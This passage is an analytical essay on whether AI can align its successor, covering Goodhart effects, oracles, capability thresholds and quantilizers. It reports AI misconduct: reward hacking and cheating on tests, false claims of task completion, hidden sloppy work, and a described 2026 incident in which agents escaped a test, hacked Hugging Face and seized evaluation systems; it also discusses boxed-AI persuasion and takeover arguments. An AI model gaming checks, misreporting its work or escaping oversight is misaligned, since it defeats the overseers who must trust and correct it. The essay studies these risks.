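Maier and colleagues build a general warning on the same mechanism. They criticise what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training yields a model that actually satisfies the objective its developers set. They write *f̂* for the trained model, *f*\* for the best possible one and *L* for how badly a model does on the objective across the situations it will really meet. The gap between the two models then has three parts:

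*L*(*f̂*) − *L*(*f*\*) = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error

Optimisation error arises because developers have limited computing power and stop training before it reaches the best settings. Estimation error comes from using a finite sample of data in place of the whole world. Approximation error arises because a finite network cannot represent the ideal function exactly. None of the three can be negative, and in practice none is zero. Misspecification adds further error because the objective itself only approximates what the developers want.

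The paper argues that strong optimisation can turn such gaps into what it calls a strong Goodhart regime, in which the result gets worse for the developers, possibly without limit, as the proxy score rises. It considers this plausibly the default outcome. It also argues that systems pursuing almost any goal benefit from staying in operation and avoiding restrictions, so such a failure could end in a permanent loss of control. Because nobody can know in advance when further optimisation will start making the result worse, the paper concludes that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI.

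The first half of this argument is hard to dispute, but the step from a gap to a collapse is much weaker. In the model with normally distributed luck, the error persists, but the best of a million candidates is still better than the best of a thousand. Whether more optimisation helps or harms depends on how the error is distributed. Maier and colleagues rely on the claim that, without a mathematical description of the gap, developers cannot tell a harmless gap from a ruinous one. That is a reason for caution, and perhaps for limiting optimisation, but it doesn't show that ruin is the usual outcome.

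Developers can sometimes find the turning point by experiment. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used an AI scoring model, which they called the gold model, in place of human judgement, and trained other models to imitate its scores. They then optimised a language model's answers against an imitation. The imitation's score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose at first and then fell. They could see the turn because they had the gold model to compare with, but the laboratory has no equivalent for checking whether a more capable successor will stay safe once people depend on it.

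Kovarik and colleagues examine a more extreme claim, which they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. Its weak version is that pursuing virtually any goal specification to the extreme would result in human extinction. They take no position on whether this is true. They set out a representative argument for it and ask what a formal model would need to contain to be useful for testing that argument.

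The argument starts from the premise that human values are hard to specify perfectly. An AI with a flawed goal has reasons to dismantle its surroundings for resources, and humans need those surroundings to survive. Restrictions might prevent this, but a sufficiently powerful AI could get around them by getting people to act for it, building successors, disabling the restrictions or doing something its designers had not foreseen.

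Kovarik and colleagues compare the task with settling a dispute over whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model can be wrong about many things and still help settle that dispute, but it has to allow for the Moon's motion. Likewise, a model for testing the extinction argument cannot have "help" and "harm" as ready-made actions, because the difficulty of defining them is part of the argument. The AI in the model must be able to take apart almost anything and have at least one way around restrictions, and one possible outcome must represent extinction.

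For a rigorous theoretical answer, experts must also be able to find near-optimal strategies in the model and prove them near-optimal. Each requirement adds complexity, and Kovarik and colleagues suspect that current scientific methods may be unable to reveal the dynamics, whether or not the risk is real.

The calculation with a million designs fails their first requirement because it labels designs good or bad from the start. It explains how selection can defeat a checker, but it doesn't show how many real designs are bad or how bad they are. The weak version also leaves out how much optimisation it takes before things go wrong, which is what a developer would most like to know.

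### Agents that do not search for flaws

Some alignment researchers accept that a search for the highest score will find the checker's errors, but deny that a capable agent has to work this way. For example, one student of French might want to speak the language, while another, like the approval-seeking system, wants the highest mark the examiner will give. The second student notices that the examiner overrates quotations from his favourite poet, and eventually finds an essay full of nonsense that would get full marks. The first student could write the same essay, but she has no reason to look for it because it wouldn't improve her French.

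On this view, the mistake is to build an agent whose only aim is a high evaluation. Even a simple goal, such as planting flowers, goes wrong if the agent searches for whatever plan a grader will rate most highly as flower-planting. Since simple goals fail too, the problem may be the agent's design rather than the complexity of human values.

The reply holds when an agent cares about the outcome itself and considers a fairly ordinary range of plans. A researcher who chooses among three projects while in a bad mood may pick the wrong one, but the error is unlikely to be catastrophic. If the same researcher could search every possible project and always took the one that seemed best, chance errors in judgement would make the chosen project look better than it was, however sincere the researcher was. An agent that wants the right thing has no motive to look for such errors, but a very wide search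 can still find them by accident.

Optimisation can also happen outside the agent. Suppose the laboratory trains a thousand systems and keeps the one whose safety report most impresses reviewers. Even if none of the systems is trying to impress anyone, the laboratory is searching for a high score. The reply doesn't cover this search, because it concerns how a finished agent makes decisions. Developers who train agents with graders also still have to find out which of the two students they are getting.

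An Anthropic experiment in August 2026 suggests that a model can cheat on graded tasks and still behave well when no grading is involved. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, researchers trained a version of Claude, which they named Hacker Opus, on the worst training environments they could find, to learn how malformed tasks affect alignment. It cheated readily on graded tasks but did no worse than the regular model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the open internet. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

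Exame's *Quando a IA trapaceia* (2026), which appears to describe the same study, cautions that the researchers designed the study to investigate this behaviour under controlled conditions. The result does not show how often ordinary models behave this way. If the pattern is general, though, it complicates self-alignment. A request for a design that reviewers will accept or reject closely resembles a graded task, so a model's good conduct in ordinary conversation may be a poor guide to how it handles that request.

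### What training for high scores has produced

Developers have seen many real examples of reward hacking, in which an AI scores well by a strategy its developers did not intend. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, lists some of the proxies that make it possible, such as user ratings in place of helpful conversation and passed tests in place of working code. An early case came from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over three targets as they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20% more than human players.

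That agent had no representation of a reviewer and only repeated what had earned points. Today's models contain far more information about how people test them, and some of their shortcuts mislead the tester.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites two figures, taken from the developers' 2026 documents, for how models behave on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. The figures cannot be used to rank the models, because one counts attempts to cheat and the other counts false reports.

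Impossible tasks are also the most likely to produce cheating, because no honest solution can pass and only a fault in the check can earn a high score. In the calculation with a million designs, this is like setting the number of good designs to zero. The figures are therefore a bad guide to everyday programming, but they may be a better guide to the laboratory's request. Nobody knows whether the current system can find a safe design for its successor. If it can't, the staff need it to tell them so, and these models often failed to report that a programming task was impossible.

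Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports a similar pattern outside the tests. Models often make sloppy or incomplete work look good, mostly on large or difficult tasks and on work that a program cannot easily check. They often do not mention the cheating later, even to a user who would obviously want to know. Alignment research involves a lot of work that is large, difficult or hard for a program to check.

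Christiano made this behaviour a central theme of three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking only for himself. According to the host's summary in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he believes that current training produces models that increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get high scores. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports that he told journalists before the lectures that his own method "will probably break down at some point".

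Penalties for cheating may make the problem harder to see. MeteoWeb's *Il rischio di un controllo da parte dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reports the argument that punishment teaches a model to cheat more carefully. If a model has 100 ways to cheat and reviewers notice 90 of them, a penalty discourages those 90, and only the other ten still benefit the model. In La Nación's *Por qué algunos modelos de IA mienten y hacen trampa*, Jeffrey Ladish, director of the research organisation Palisade Research, compares the effort to stop cheating to a game of whack-a-mole and says that smarter models get better at hiding the behaviour.

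Christiano's lectures drew heavily on an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), agents in a supposedly isolated test found that cheating was the fastest way to complete their tasks, and that they would lose marks if the evaluators noticed. They broke out onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code, to learn more about how OpenAI was evaluating them. In less than a week they had taken over parts of OpenAI's internal systems and were giving themselves high scores. About 700 agents took part, according to a news agency figure that MeteoWeb repeats.

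These agents had stopped looking for answers that would satisfy the checker and had targeted the checker itself. According to the lectures, the incident followed nearly the same path as an attempted AI takeover would. The host notes in the summary, however, that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he says that all such estimates are subjective and that no quantitative model supports them. The incident is good evidence that training can produce agents that will attack a scoring system, but weaker evidence that they would seek power for anything beyond their scores. Hacker Opus's behaviour when no grader was visible points towards a narrower problem.

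In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu sees no compelling evidence that better-trained and better-monitored models would escape human control. He blames developers for optimising relentlessly for crude measures such as user approval and test results. He quotes the OpenAI agents' reasoning for continuing with a hack they had identified as out of bounds: "task impossible, peers doing it". He recommends building AI for narrow uses with carefully calibrated measures.

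Acemoglu and Christiano agree about the mechanism but disagree about how far it will go. Acemoglu's remedy suits tasks such as reading medical scans, where doctors can eventually find out which diagnoses were right. It is less useful to a laboratory that wants a generally capable successor, because the staff cannot let the successor cause disasters in order to calibrate a measure of safety.

Another approach is to reward models for how they reach an answer as well as for getting it right. In an experiment described in Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers they were told not to open. With ordinary training, the models learned to look at the answers almost every time. The researchers then used a probe, a small AI model that detects patterns of internal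 activity associated with cheating, and penalised the models when it detected those patterns. Goodfire says this sharply reduced the impulse to cheat.

The probe gives developers evidence that the finished answer doesn't contain, which is an advantage over reading the same report more strictly. But once developers train against it, the probe becomes part of the check, and training may favour forms of cheating that it misses. Goodfire has so far tried the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the most advanced systems.

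## The choice between a weak oracle and a powerful optimiser

The harder a system searches for a high score, the more likely it is to find flaws in the scoring, so the laboratory might look for help from a system that does less. An oracle seems the natural choice because it would only advise the staff on how to align the successor, and they would build it themselves. *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, credits Bostrom with the name and notes that people regularly propose oracles as a way to make superintelligence safe.

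### Why an oracle has to optimise

*Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that an AI would have to optimise even if it only answered questions. People who propose such an oracle often say it would need no goals, but Yudkowsky replied that they overlook most of what answering a question involves. Someone who tells a stranger the time hardly feels that they are pursuing a goal. But they want to answer, and they rely on a brain that evolution shaped, a watch they earned the money to buy and skills they have practised since infancy. An oracle would likewise have to decide what to learn, extract what matters from its data and find a good answer among an enormous number of possible ones. Yudkowsky also expected it to improve its own code. He counts all of these tasks as optimisation because each requires hitting a small target among many options.

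Part of this argument is out of date. Language models didn't plan their own learning; developers ran the training that made them capable. The optimisation still happened, but much of it finished before the model answered any questions, and it doesn't follow that the finished model has goals of its own. Yudkowsky's point holds better for questions nobody has answered, because the model can't find the answers in human writing and has to search for them.

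The laboratory is asking the kind of question that Yudkowsky imagines typing into an oracle, "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" The oracle could answer only if it fully understood what "the right thing" means, so he thinks building it would be as hard as building the aligned AI directly. He may be overstating the difficulty, because an AI that knows what people value may be easier to build than one that cares about it. But the staff would then depend on an oracle that might not warn them if its advice was about to make them lose something they valued.

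A simple rule against side effects would not help. One proposal Yudkowsky had heard gives the AI an infinitely bad score if it affects the world in any way except through its answers. But even a spinning hard drive slightly moves the things around it, so everything the AI can do gets the same infinitely bad score, and the rule gives it no reason to choose one option over another.

### Safer than an agent, but not safe

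Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom were more hopeful in *Thinking inside the box*, though they still considered oracles dangerous. Armstrong gives the reasons for hope in a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. A confined oracle has no factory or robots, so it has fewer ways to escape. Its task is also easier to define, since the difference between Hitler and Gandhi, for example, "is not relevant" to a safe oracle. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each give an autonomous AI different values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately.

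The difference matters again when the staff ask what goals the successor should have. A good answer depends on whose values count and how the successor should interpret them, so the oracle loses much of its advantage on the central question of self-alignment. It keeps the advantage on narrower questions, such as whether a particular training method makes a model more likely to lie.

Confinement also doesn't stop an AI from persuading people. Armstrong cites experiments in which Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and other people played gatekeepers, who would earn $10 if they kept him in. He persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out in three of five attempts. An oracle could also offer people a useful technology with a hidden flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody dared to switch it off.

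One of Armstrong's safeguards is to test a random sample of the oracle's answers. The staff choose the sample after the oracle has answered, so it can't tell which answers they will check. If 1,000 random answers are all correct, the staff can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of its answers are wrong. But an oracle that lied in one answer out of 100,000 would pass the same test about 99% of the time, and one lie about the successor might be enough. The method also works only for questions that people could answer themselves given enough time, and the staff are consulting the oracle because they can't answer theirs.

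### A dangerous plan without a dangerous author

The oracle's advice could be dangerous even if the oracle is honest, stays in its box and has no wish to influence anyone, because people may carry the advice out. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a partly fictionalised dialogue with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, explains why, using the example of a request for a cure for cancer.

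If we ranked every possible plan for curing cancer by how likely it was to work, most of the plans near the top would involve acquiring resources, because the work requires them. Most would also rely on consequentialism, meaning choosing actions by their expected results, because this is a simple and effective way to reach almost any goal. Human values are much more complicated, so only a small share of the plans that work would respect them. All of this is true before any agent chooses a plan or acts on one.

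Suppose that, by the report's measure of optimisation power, it takes 20 bits to narrow the plans that would work down to those that also respect human values. Each bit halves the options, so about one working plan in a million is acceptable. If the staff asked for 100 randomly chosen working plans, only about one batch in 10,000 would contain an acceptable one, and they would still have to recognise it.

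An oracle wouldn't draw plans at random, though. A language model has learned from plans that people wrote, most of which assume the planner shouldn't hurt anyone. This should help with tasks that resemble what people already do. It should help less if the staff have rejected every familiar plan as too weak and keep asking for something stronger.

In the discussion below the dialogue, a commenter who is evidently Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replaces "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous unsolved maths problem), founding a billion-dollar company, solving alignment and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, but it plainly fails for chess, since chess programs search through moves and their consequences without threatening anyone. Ngo accepts that the argument probably works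 for taking over the galaxy. He asks where between these two tasks the danger begins, and why.

Other commenters suggest that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how closely it involves the outside world. One points out that even chess could become dangerous if the oracle were asked for any plan likely to win. It might advise the player to ask the opposing grandmaster about his trip to Madrid, hinting at knowledge of an affair, so that he would lose on purpose. Ngo agrees that a system that plans this broadly would win more often. But he doubts that training for good play would necessarily produce such a system, because a system can play very well without planning this broadly.

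### A window between useful and dangerous

The disagreement is easier to state with two thresholds. Let *u* be the lowest power at which an AI could do the alignment work the laboratory needs, and let *d* be the lowest power at which it could cause an irreversible disaster if its aims or advice were bad. The laboratory can rely on the AI's weakness for safety only if *u* < *d*, by using a system with power *p* such that *u* ≤ *p* < *d*. If *u* ≥ *d*, any system strong enough to help is also strong enough to cause the disaster.

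The staff also have to find the window and stop inside it. Suppose that, on an invented scale, systems become useful at *u* = 60 and dangerous at *d* = 80. If the staff can measure power only to within 15 points, a system measured at 70 could be as weak as 55, too weak to help, or as strong as 85, which is dangerous. If each generation is 25 points stronger than the last, they could go from 58 to 83 and skip the window entirely. If the strongest systems in the industry gain five points a month, the laboratory has four months from when those systems reach 60 to do the work before someone has a dangerous one.

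A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* sees the size of the steps in AI capability as a serious problem. Progress may be gradual until an AI can do research on its own, and then jump. Plans that use AIs as researchers to build defences against misaligned AI would have to stop at a system that can do the research but isn't yet much more competent than people.

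### Yudkowsky's case that there is no window

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky denies that a useful window exists. He would accept an AI that carried out some decisive feat of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so he isn't demanding perfect values.

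He expects that two years after the leading developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, five others will be able to as well. Building a harmless system doesn't solve this problem. A sponge is very safe, he writes, but building one doesn't stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that somebody has to use AI for a "pivotal" act that prevents everyone else from building an unaligned one. His example, which he does not recommend, is destroying every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train AI.

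People can't do anything so powerful themselves, or they wouldn't need the AI. The AI must therefore know something about the world that they don't, and they can't use their own knowledge to work out everything its plan would do. If they could foresee all the effects, the AI would be much weaker than people in that field. Yudkowsky concludes that no output is both decisive and safe to use after a human check, so he puts *u* above *d*.

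The step from "people could not have found this" to "people cannot check this" is the weakest part of the argument. A locksmith's customer can see the door is open without knowing how to pick a lock, and mathematicians can often check a proof they could never have found. Yudkowsky's claim is more convincing for a long series of actions in the outside world, whose results depend on things nobody has listed. A design for a successor AI may be closer to this case, since its worst effects would come after people had begun to rely on it.

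Yudkowsky also says that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that really work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. So he accepts that a written answer could be enough. The textbook would help because its readers would know that its ideas had worked, which they wouldn't know about an oracle's book even if it looked just as good.

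### The case for a window

Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, when failure would be catastrophic, and that there is no guarantee the problem can be solved. But he expects people to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and failures before then, and he accuses Yudkowsky of confusing the need to succeed on the first critical try with the much stronger claim that they can't learn anything beforehand.

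The two positions are closer than this suggests. Yudkowsky agrees that weaker systems can provide "all sorts of information", but he doubts that the lessons will carry over, because some problems may first appear when an AI really could defeat its creators. A system that can't escape never faces a real choice about whether to do so. Developers can stage such a choice for a weak system, but he expects the resulting fixes to fail in a much stronger one. The main disagreement is therefore about how much of what the staff learn below *d* remains true above it.

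In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky is hopeful about what he calls "limited AI". Developers could train a system to write the code a particular person would write, instead of whatever code best achieves a goal. They could also build systems whose goals extend only a few hours ahead or are easy to satisfy, or systems that lack some abilities, such as understanding human psychology. Teams of such systems might do more than any one of them. For example, a slow AI could consider hundreds of versions of each line of code, and a fast one could learn to imitate its choices.

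Karnofsky thinks that these limited systems might do a great deal of alignment research before anyone needs an unlimited one. They might also produce convincing demonstrations of the risks and repair security flaws that a dangerous AI could exploit. Together, these steps could make the next stage safer, though none of them is a pivotal act in Yudkowsky's sense. Karnofsky warns that the same systems could speed up work on more powerful AI, so the plan also requires developers to put safety research first.

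### Is power one quantity?

The model with *u* and *d* treats power as a single number, but chess programs show that a system can be far better than people at one task and useless at others. Ngo hopes that the first AIs to do groundbreaking science will be much better at science than at taking over the world. He suggests that evolution selected humans strongly for pursuing goals in the world and much less for abstract thought, so a machine might surpass humans at research while being less of an agent. If so, the staff should compare research ability with *u* and takeover ability with *d*, and the window could be wide.

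Yudkowsky replies that abilities generalise. Nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because both take the same skills. Alignment research seems unusually exposed to this problem. A system that can predict every way a successor might fool its reviewers has knowledge it could use to fool reviewers itself. Withholding knowledge of human psychology might work for a system that looks for bugs in training code, but not for one that has to write a statement of human goals.

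The model also treats the alignment work as a single task. If the staff could divide it into 1,000 small tasks, *u* would fall to the power needed for the hardest one, and people could check many of the results. But the whole design might fail if any result were wrong. If each result had a 99.9% chance of being right and errors were independent, all 1,000 would be right only about 37% of the time. Someone also has to choose the tasks and fit the results together, which may be the hardest part.

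Finally, a system above *d* could cause a disaster but might still be well behaved. Yudkowsky himself says a successful project would have to operate an AI that could kill everyone but whose design prevents it from doing so. Above *d*, though, the laboratory has to rely on the system being aligned, because it is no longer too weak to cause a disaster. If the staff could already establish that it was aligned, they would have solved much of the problem they wanted it to solve.

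### Why not use an AI below human level?

The online forum question *Why Can't Sub-AGI Solve AI Alignment?* is a good test of these distinctions. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. The questioner reasons that researchers with PhDs would eventually solve alignment, and that their intelligence is below AGI. The questioner adds that current AI seems aligned as far as its abilities allow, and that there is no clear reason for it to become unaligned before it reaches PhD level. On this view, developers could train an AI to that level, stop, and have it solve alignment without improving itself.

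This claim depends heavily on the word "eventually". Yudkowsky also thinks that people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and could retry as often as they liked. AI could supply the equivalent of the hundred years. Ten thousand copies of a PhD-level system, each working ten times as fast as a person, would do as much work in a year as a thousand researchers in a century. But they couldn't supply the retries, because a failed test of a dangerous successor might make further attempts impossible. Ten thousand fast, tireless researchers who can share everything they learn may also be more dangerous than the phrase "below AGI" suggests.

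The questioner is least sure that AI will stay aligned up to PhD level. But an AI that proves unaligned at that level may have had the wrong aims all along and been too weak for them to matter, so good behaviour at low power can't show that its aims are good. Stopping the AI from improving itself gives less protection than it appears to, because its task is to design a more capable successor.

This doesn't make the proposal hopeless. PhD-level systems could still run experiments, look for faults in proposed methods and explain their findings to people who could follow them. But the proposal needs those people to judge the final answer, however many researchers work on it.

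### When delegating to a misaligned agent pays

People often hand decisions to someone whose interests differ from theirs, such as a financial adviser who charges a fee they would rather not pay. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) work out when a person should hand decisions to an AI in the same way. They consider how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and what options are available to it (its "reach").

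Handing over every possible decision requires almost perfect alignment. Even if the person and the AI have the same values, she must trust its estimates completely. Whenever she learns that it expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she must expect that too. If their values may differ, then once she learns its beliefs and values, the AI must share any preference she has between two actions. The proof assumes that both choose the action with the highest expected value, that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the range of possible actions is rich enough. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that real AI systems often don't behave like this.

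Handing over one kind of decision can be worthwhile under much weaker conditions. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values and must decide whether to open boxes. Bob can open two boxes that Alice can't. Each is equally likely to face any of the boxes they can open, and an unopened box yields nothing.

| Box | Equally likely payoffs | Average if opened | Expected result of a good decision | Who has access |
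|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Alice and Bob |
| A2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | 0 | Alice and Bob |
| A3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | 0 (leave it shut) | Alice and Bob |
| A4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Bob |
| A5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | Bob |

Alice makes 2/3, or about 0.67, on average if she decides for herself, and 9.5/5, or 1.90, if Bob decides for her. If Bob wants a fee, he is slightly misaligned with Alice, but she should still delegate if the fee is below 1.23, the difference between the two averages.

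Reach can also make delegation worse. If Bob also opened a sixth box for reasons of his own, and Alice lost 20 as a result, her average would fall to (9.5 − 20)/6, or −1.75. She would then do better alone, even if Bob worked for nothing. The laboratory's possible losses are far larger. If a disaster meant a loss of a million on the same scale, a one in 800,000 chance of it would cancel the whole gain of 1.23.

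This makes delegation reasonable for limited research tasks whose worst results the staff can bound. Delegating the design of a successor is different. The successor will make decisions that nobody listed in advance, so delegating its design comes close to handing over every decision. Herrmann and colleagues also note that people can learn whom to trust through repeated trials when the stakes are low, but that this becomes less practical as the stakes rise.

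### Why owners turn oracles into agents

Even if a weak oracle could do the work safely, its owner would have reasons to let it act as well as answer. A commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* observed in 2008 that an AI limited to giving advice is slow, because people have to carry the advice out. Suppose an oracle answers in one minute and staff take another 59 to check the answer and act on it. If the owner connects the oracle to software that acts on its answers at once, the work goes 60 times as fast. Connecting it takes little effort once the oracle exists, and the owner receives all the extra income but bears only part of the added risk.

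Competition makes it harder for developers to limit their systems. The same commenter predicted that a developer who insisted on an oracle would be overrun by robots from someone who hadn't. Karnofsky likewise expects AI without limits to be more powerful and useful in the end, so he thinks much depends on whether developers keep to limited systems until they can make the others safe. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay had a reasonable answer to the prediction about robots: if developers can cooperate on safety at all, they can agree to build only oracles. But such an agreement would have to cover the simple software that turns answers into actions, which inspectors might struggle to detect.

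Turning an oracle into an agent also lowers both thresholds. An AI with internet access and control of computers needs less power to cause a disaster, so *d* falls. It can run its own experiments instead of waiting for people to do them, so *u* falls too. Researchers therefore have a legitimate reason to want agents. The window could widen or narrow, depending on which threshold falls further.

### What the systems of 2026 suggest

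Present systems have passed the lower end of both scales. AI agents can reduce known faults such as deception and flattery when people choose the tests, so *u* is within reach for that kind of repair. Nobody has shown that it is within reach for designing a safe successor. The OpenAI agents that broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face did real harm, but nothing close to an irreversible disaster, so a system can evidently be below *d* and still be unsafe to leave unsupervised.

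That incident supports Christiano's view that people will see serious failures before the critical try and can learn from them. It also supports Yudkowsky's doubt that weakness is a safeguard, because the agents caused trouble well before they could have taken over the world.

The abilities that bring a system closer to *d* could grow faster than those that bring it closer to *u* if training improves AI fastest where success is easy to measure. An attack on a computer system either succeeds or fails, so developers can test it automatically and train models on the result. Much alignment research has no such test. The staff could also tell more easily that a system was approaching *d* than that it was approaching *u*, unless the system hid what it could do.

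## Limiting how hard an AI optimises

If the laboratory can't find an AI that is strong enough to help but too weak to be dangerous, it could take a stronger one and limit how hard that AI searches. Researchers have proposed limiting the score the AI aims for, the options it can choose from, what it can tell people, or how capable it becomes during training. Comparing these methods requires a measure of how much optimisation each one allows.

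### Measuring optimisation in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed ranking all the possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them, then counting those at least as good as the one it achieved. If there are *N* possible outcomes and *n* of them are at least that good, then

optimisation power = log₂(*N*/*n*) bits

A one-in-a-thousand outcome therefore takes about 10 bits.

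The number of bits depends on what the outcome is compared with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which reviews several measures, assumes a default distribution that can stand for what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. For example, a sound bridge might measure about 40 bits against random arrangements of steel, if one in a trillion is sound, but only three bits against designs by qualified engineers, if one in eight is. A limit of 10 bits therefore means little without a stated default.

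The measure also ignores effort. A program that tries every combination of a lock gets the same score as a locksmith who opens it by touch. In *How to measure optimisation power*, a critic sees no point in a measure that gives "a brain-dead algorithm full marks". For safety, the result matters more than how clever the method was. But the objection is relevant to developers who limit an AI's effort by cutting its computing time, because they can only estimate how far that limits its effects.

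A more serious problem is that bits don't measure importance. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that will save the world in one position and destroy it in the other. Setting it takes only one bit, while turning 1,000 coins heads up takes 1,000 bits and changes nothing important. The laboratory's question, "Is this successor safe to run?", also has a one-bit answer that could have very large consequences.

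A little information can also give a lot of control, as dr s (2023) argues in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*. Suppose a panel of 1,000 switches obeys a command only if the command's first digit matches a hidden coin toss, and otherwise sets every switch at random. An operator who sees the coin can set all 1,000 switches, while one who doesn't can't guarantee the position of any. Limiting what an AI can observe or say to a few bits therefore doesn't limit its effects to a few bits.

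### Stopping at good enough

The simplest way to limit how hard an AI optimises is to let it stop when its result is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. A house seller does this by accepting the first offer above a set price instead of waiting for the highest one.

A fixed threshold removes one reason to cheat. A commenter on *When to use quantilization* gives the example of teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. If every extra mark earns more money, even good teachers gain by teaching to the test. With a single bonus for reaching a set score, good teachers who care about learning can earn it honestly, though bad teachers still have a reason to game the test. Similarly, a laboratory that asked an AI for a design scoring 90, instead of the highest possible score, might get an honest design if the AI could produce one that scored 90. If the AI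 could reach 90 only by fooling the reviewers, it would still have a reason to fool them.

The threshold also does not restrict how the AI reaches it. A sound design that scores 90 and a deceptive one that scores 100 both pass, and a satisficer has no reason to prefer the sound one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) also objects that a satisficing AI might build a maximiser, because maximising is a very effective way to reach a threshold.

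Uncertainty can also push a satisficer to extremes. If its goal is to be as sure as possible that the score is at least 90, it can always become slightly surer by checking again, and more computers would let it check more often. Even a modest target therefore doesn't limit how much effort the AI might put into making sure it has met it.

*Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* studies agents that aim for a specific value instead of a minimum. In the simplest version, the agent tries to make the expected value of some variable equal to a target. An agent with a target of 90 no longer treats 100 as a success, but it can still meet the target with a plan that has a 90% chance of scoring 100 and a 10% chance of scoring 0. The plan itself therefore has to meet further conditions.

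### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent that limits how far its choices can depart from ones people already trust. Her "quantilizer" starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a human expert might take, weighted by how likely the expert is to take each one. It ranks these actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability. With *q* = 0.01, it chooses from the top 1% of what the expert might do.

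The guarantee follows from a short calculation. Let γ(*a*) be the base probability of action *a*, and let *c*(*a*) be the harm it does, which is never negative. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of *q*, so it multiplies their probabilities by 1/*q* to make them add up to 1. It gives all other actions a probability of zero. Its probability of choosing any action, *Q*(*a*), is therefore at most γ(*a*)/*q*, and so

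expected harm = Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ γ(*a*)*c*(*a*)

The last sum is the expected harm from using the base distribution. A quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that amount, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Suppose one in a million of the expert's plans would cause a disaster.

| Fraction kept, *q* | Bits of selection | Highest possible risk of disaster |
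|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the expert) | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One in a trillion | 40 | No guarantee |

The risk reaches these limits only in the worst case, where every disastrous plan scores well enough to be in the fraction that the quantilizer keeps. If disasters are equally common among high-scoring and low-scoring plans, the risk stays at one in a million.

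A laboratory could get nearly the same protection by drawing 100 plans from the base and using the one with the highest score. A plan must be among the 100 to be used, so each plan is at most 100 times as likely to be used as it would be with a single draw.

No other method gives a better score for the same guarantee. *When to use quantilization* explains that if a method makes some action far more likely than the base does, an adversary can defeat it by putting all the hidden harm in that action. An agent that maximises its score minus a penalty for unusual actions has the same weakness, because it still tends to settle on a single action, which could be the harmful one.

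The guarantee assumes that all hidden effects are harms. Suppose one plan in 1,000 has a hidden harm of a million, and another in 1,000 has a hidden benefit of a million because a careful researcher stops work and raises an alarm. On average, these effects cancel out in the base. A score that rewards fast progress might put all the harmful plans in the top 1% and none of the beneficial ones. The quantilizer would then choose a harmful plan 10% of the time, losing 100,000 on average. *When to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only copying the base gives any guarantee.

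### Where the base distribution fails

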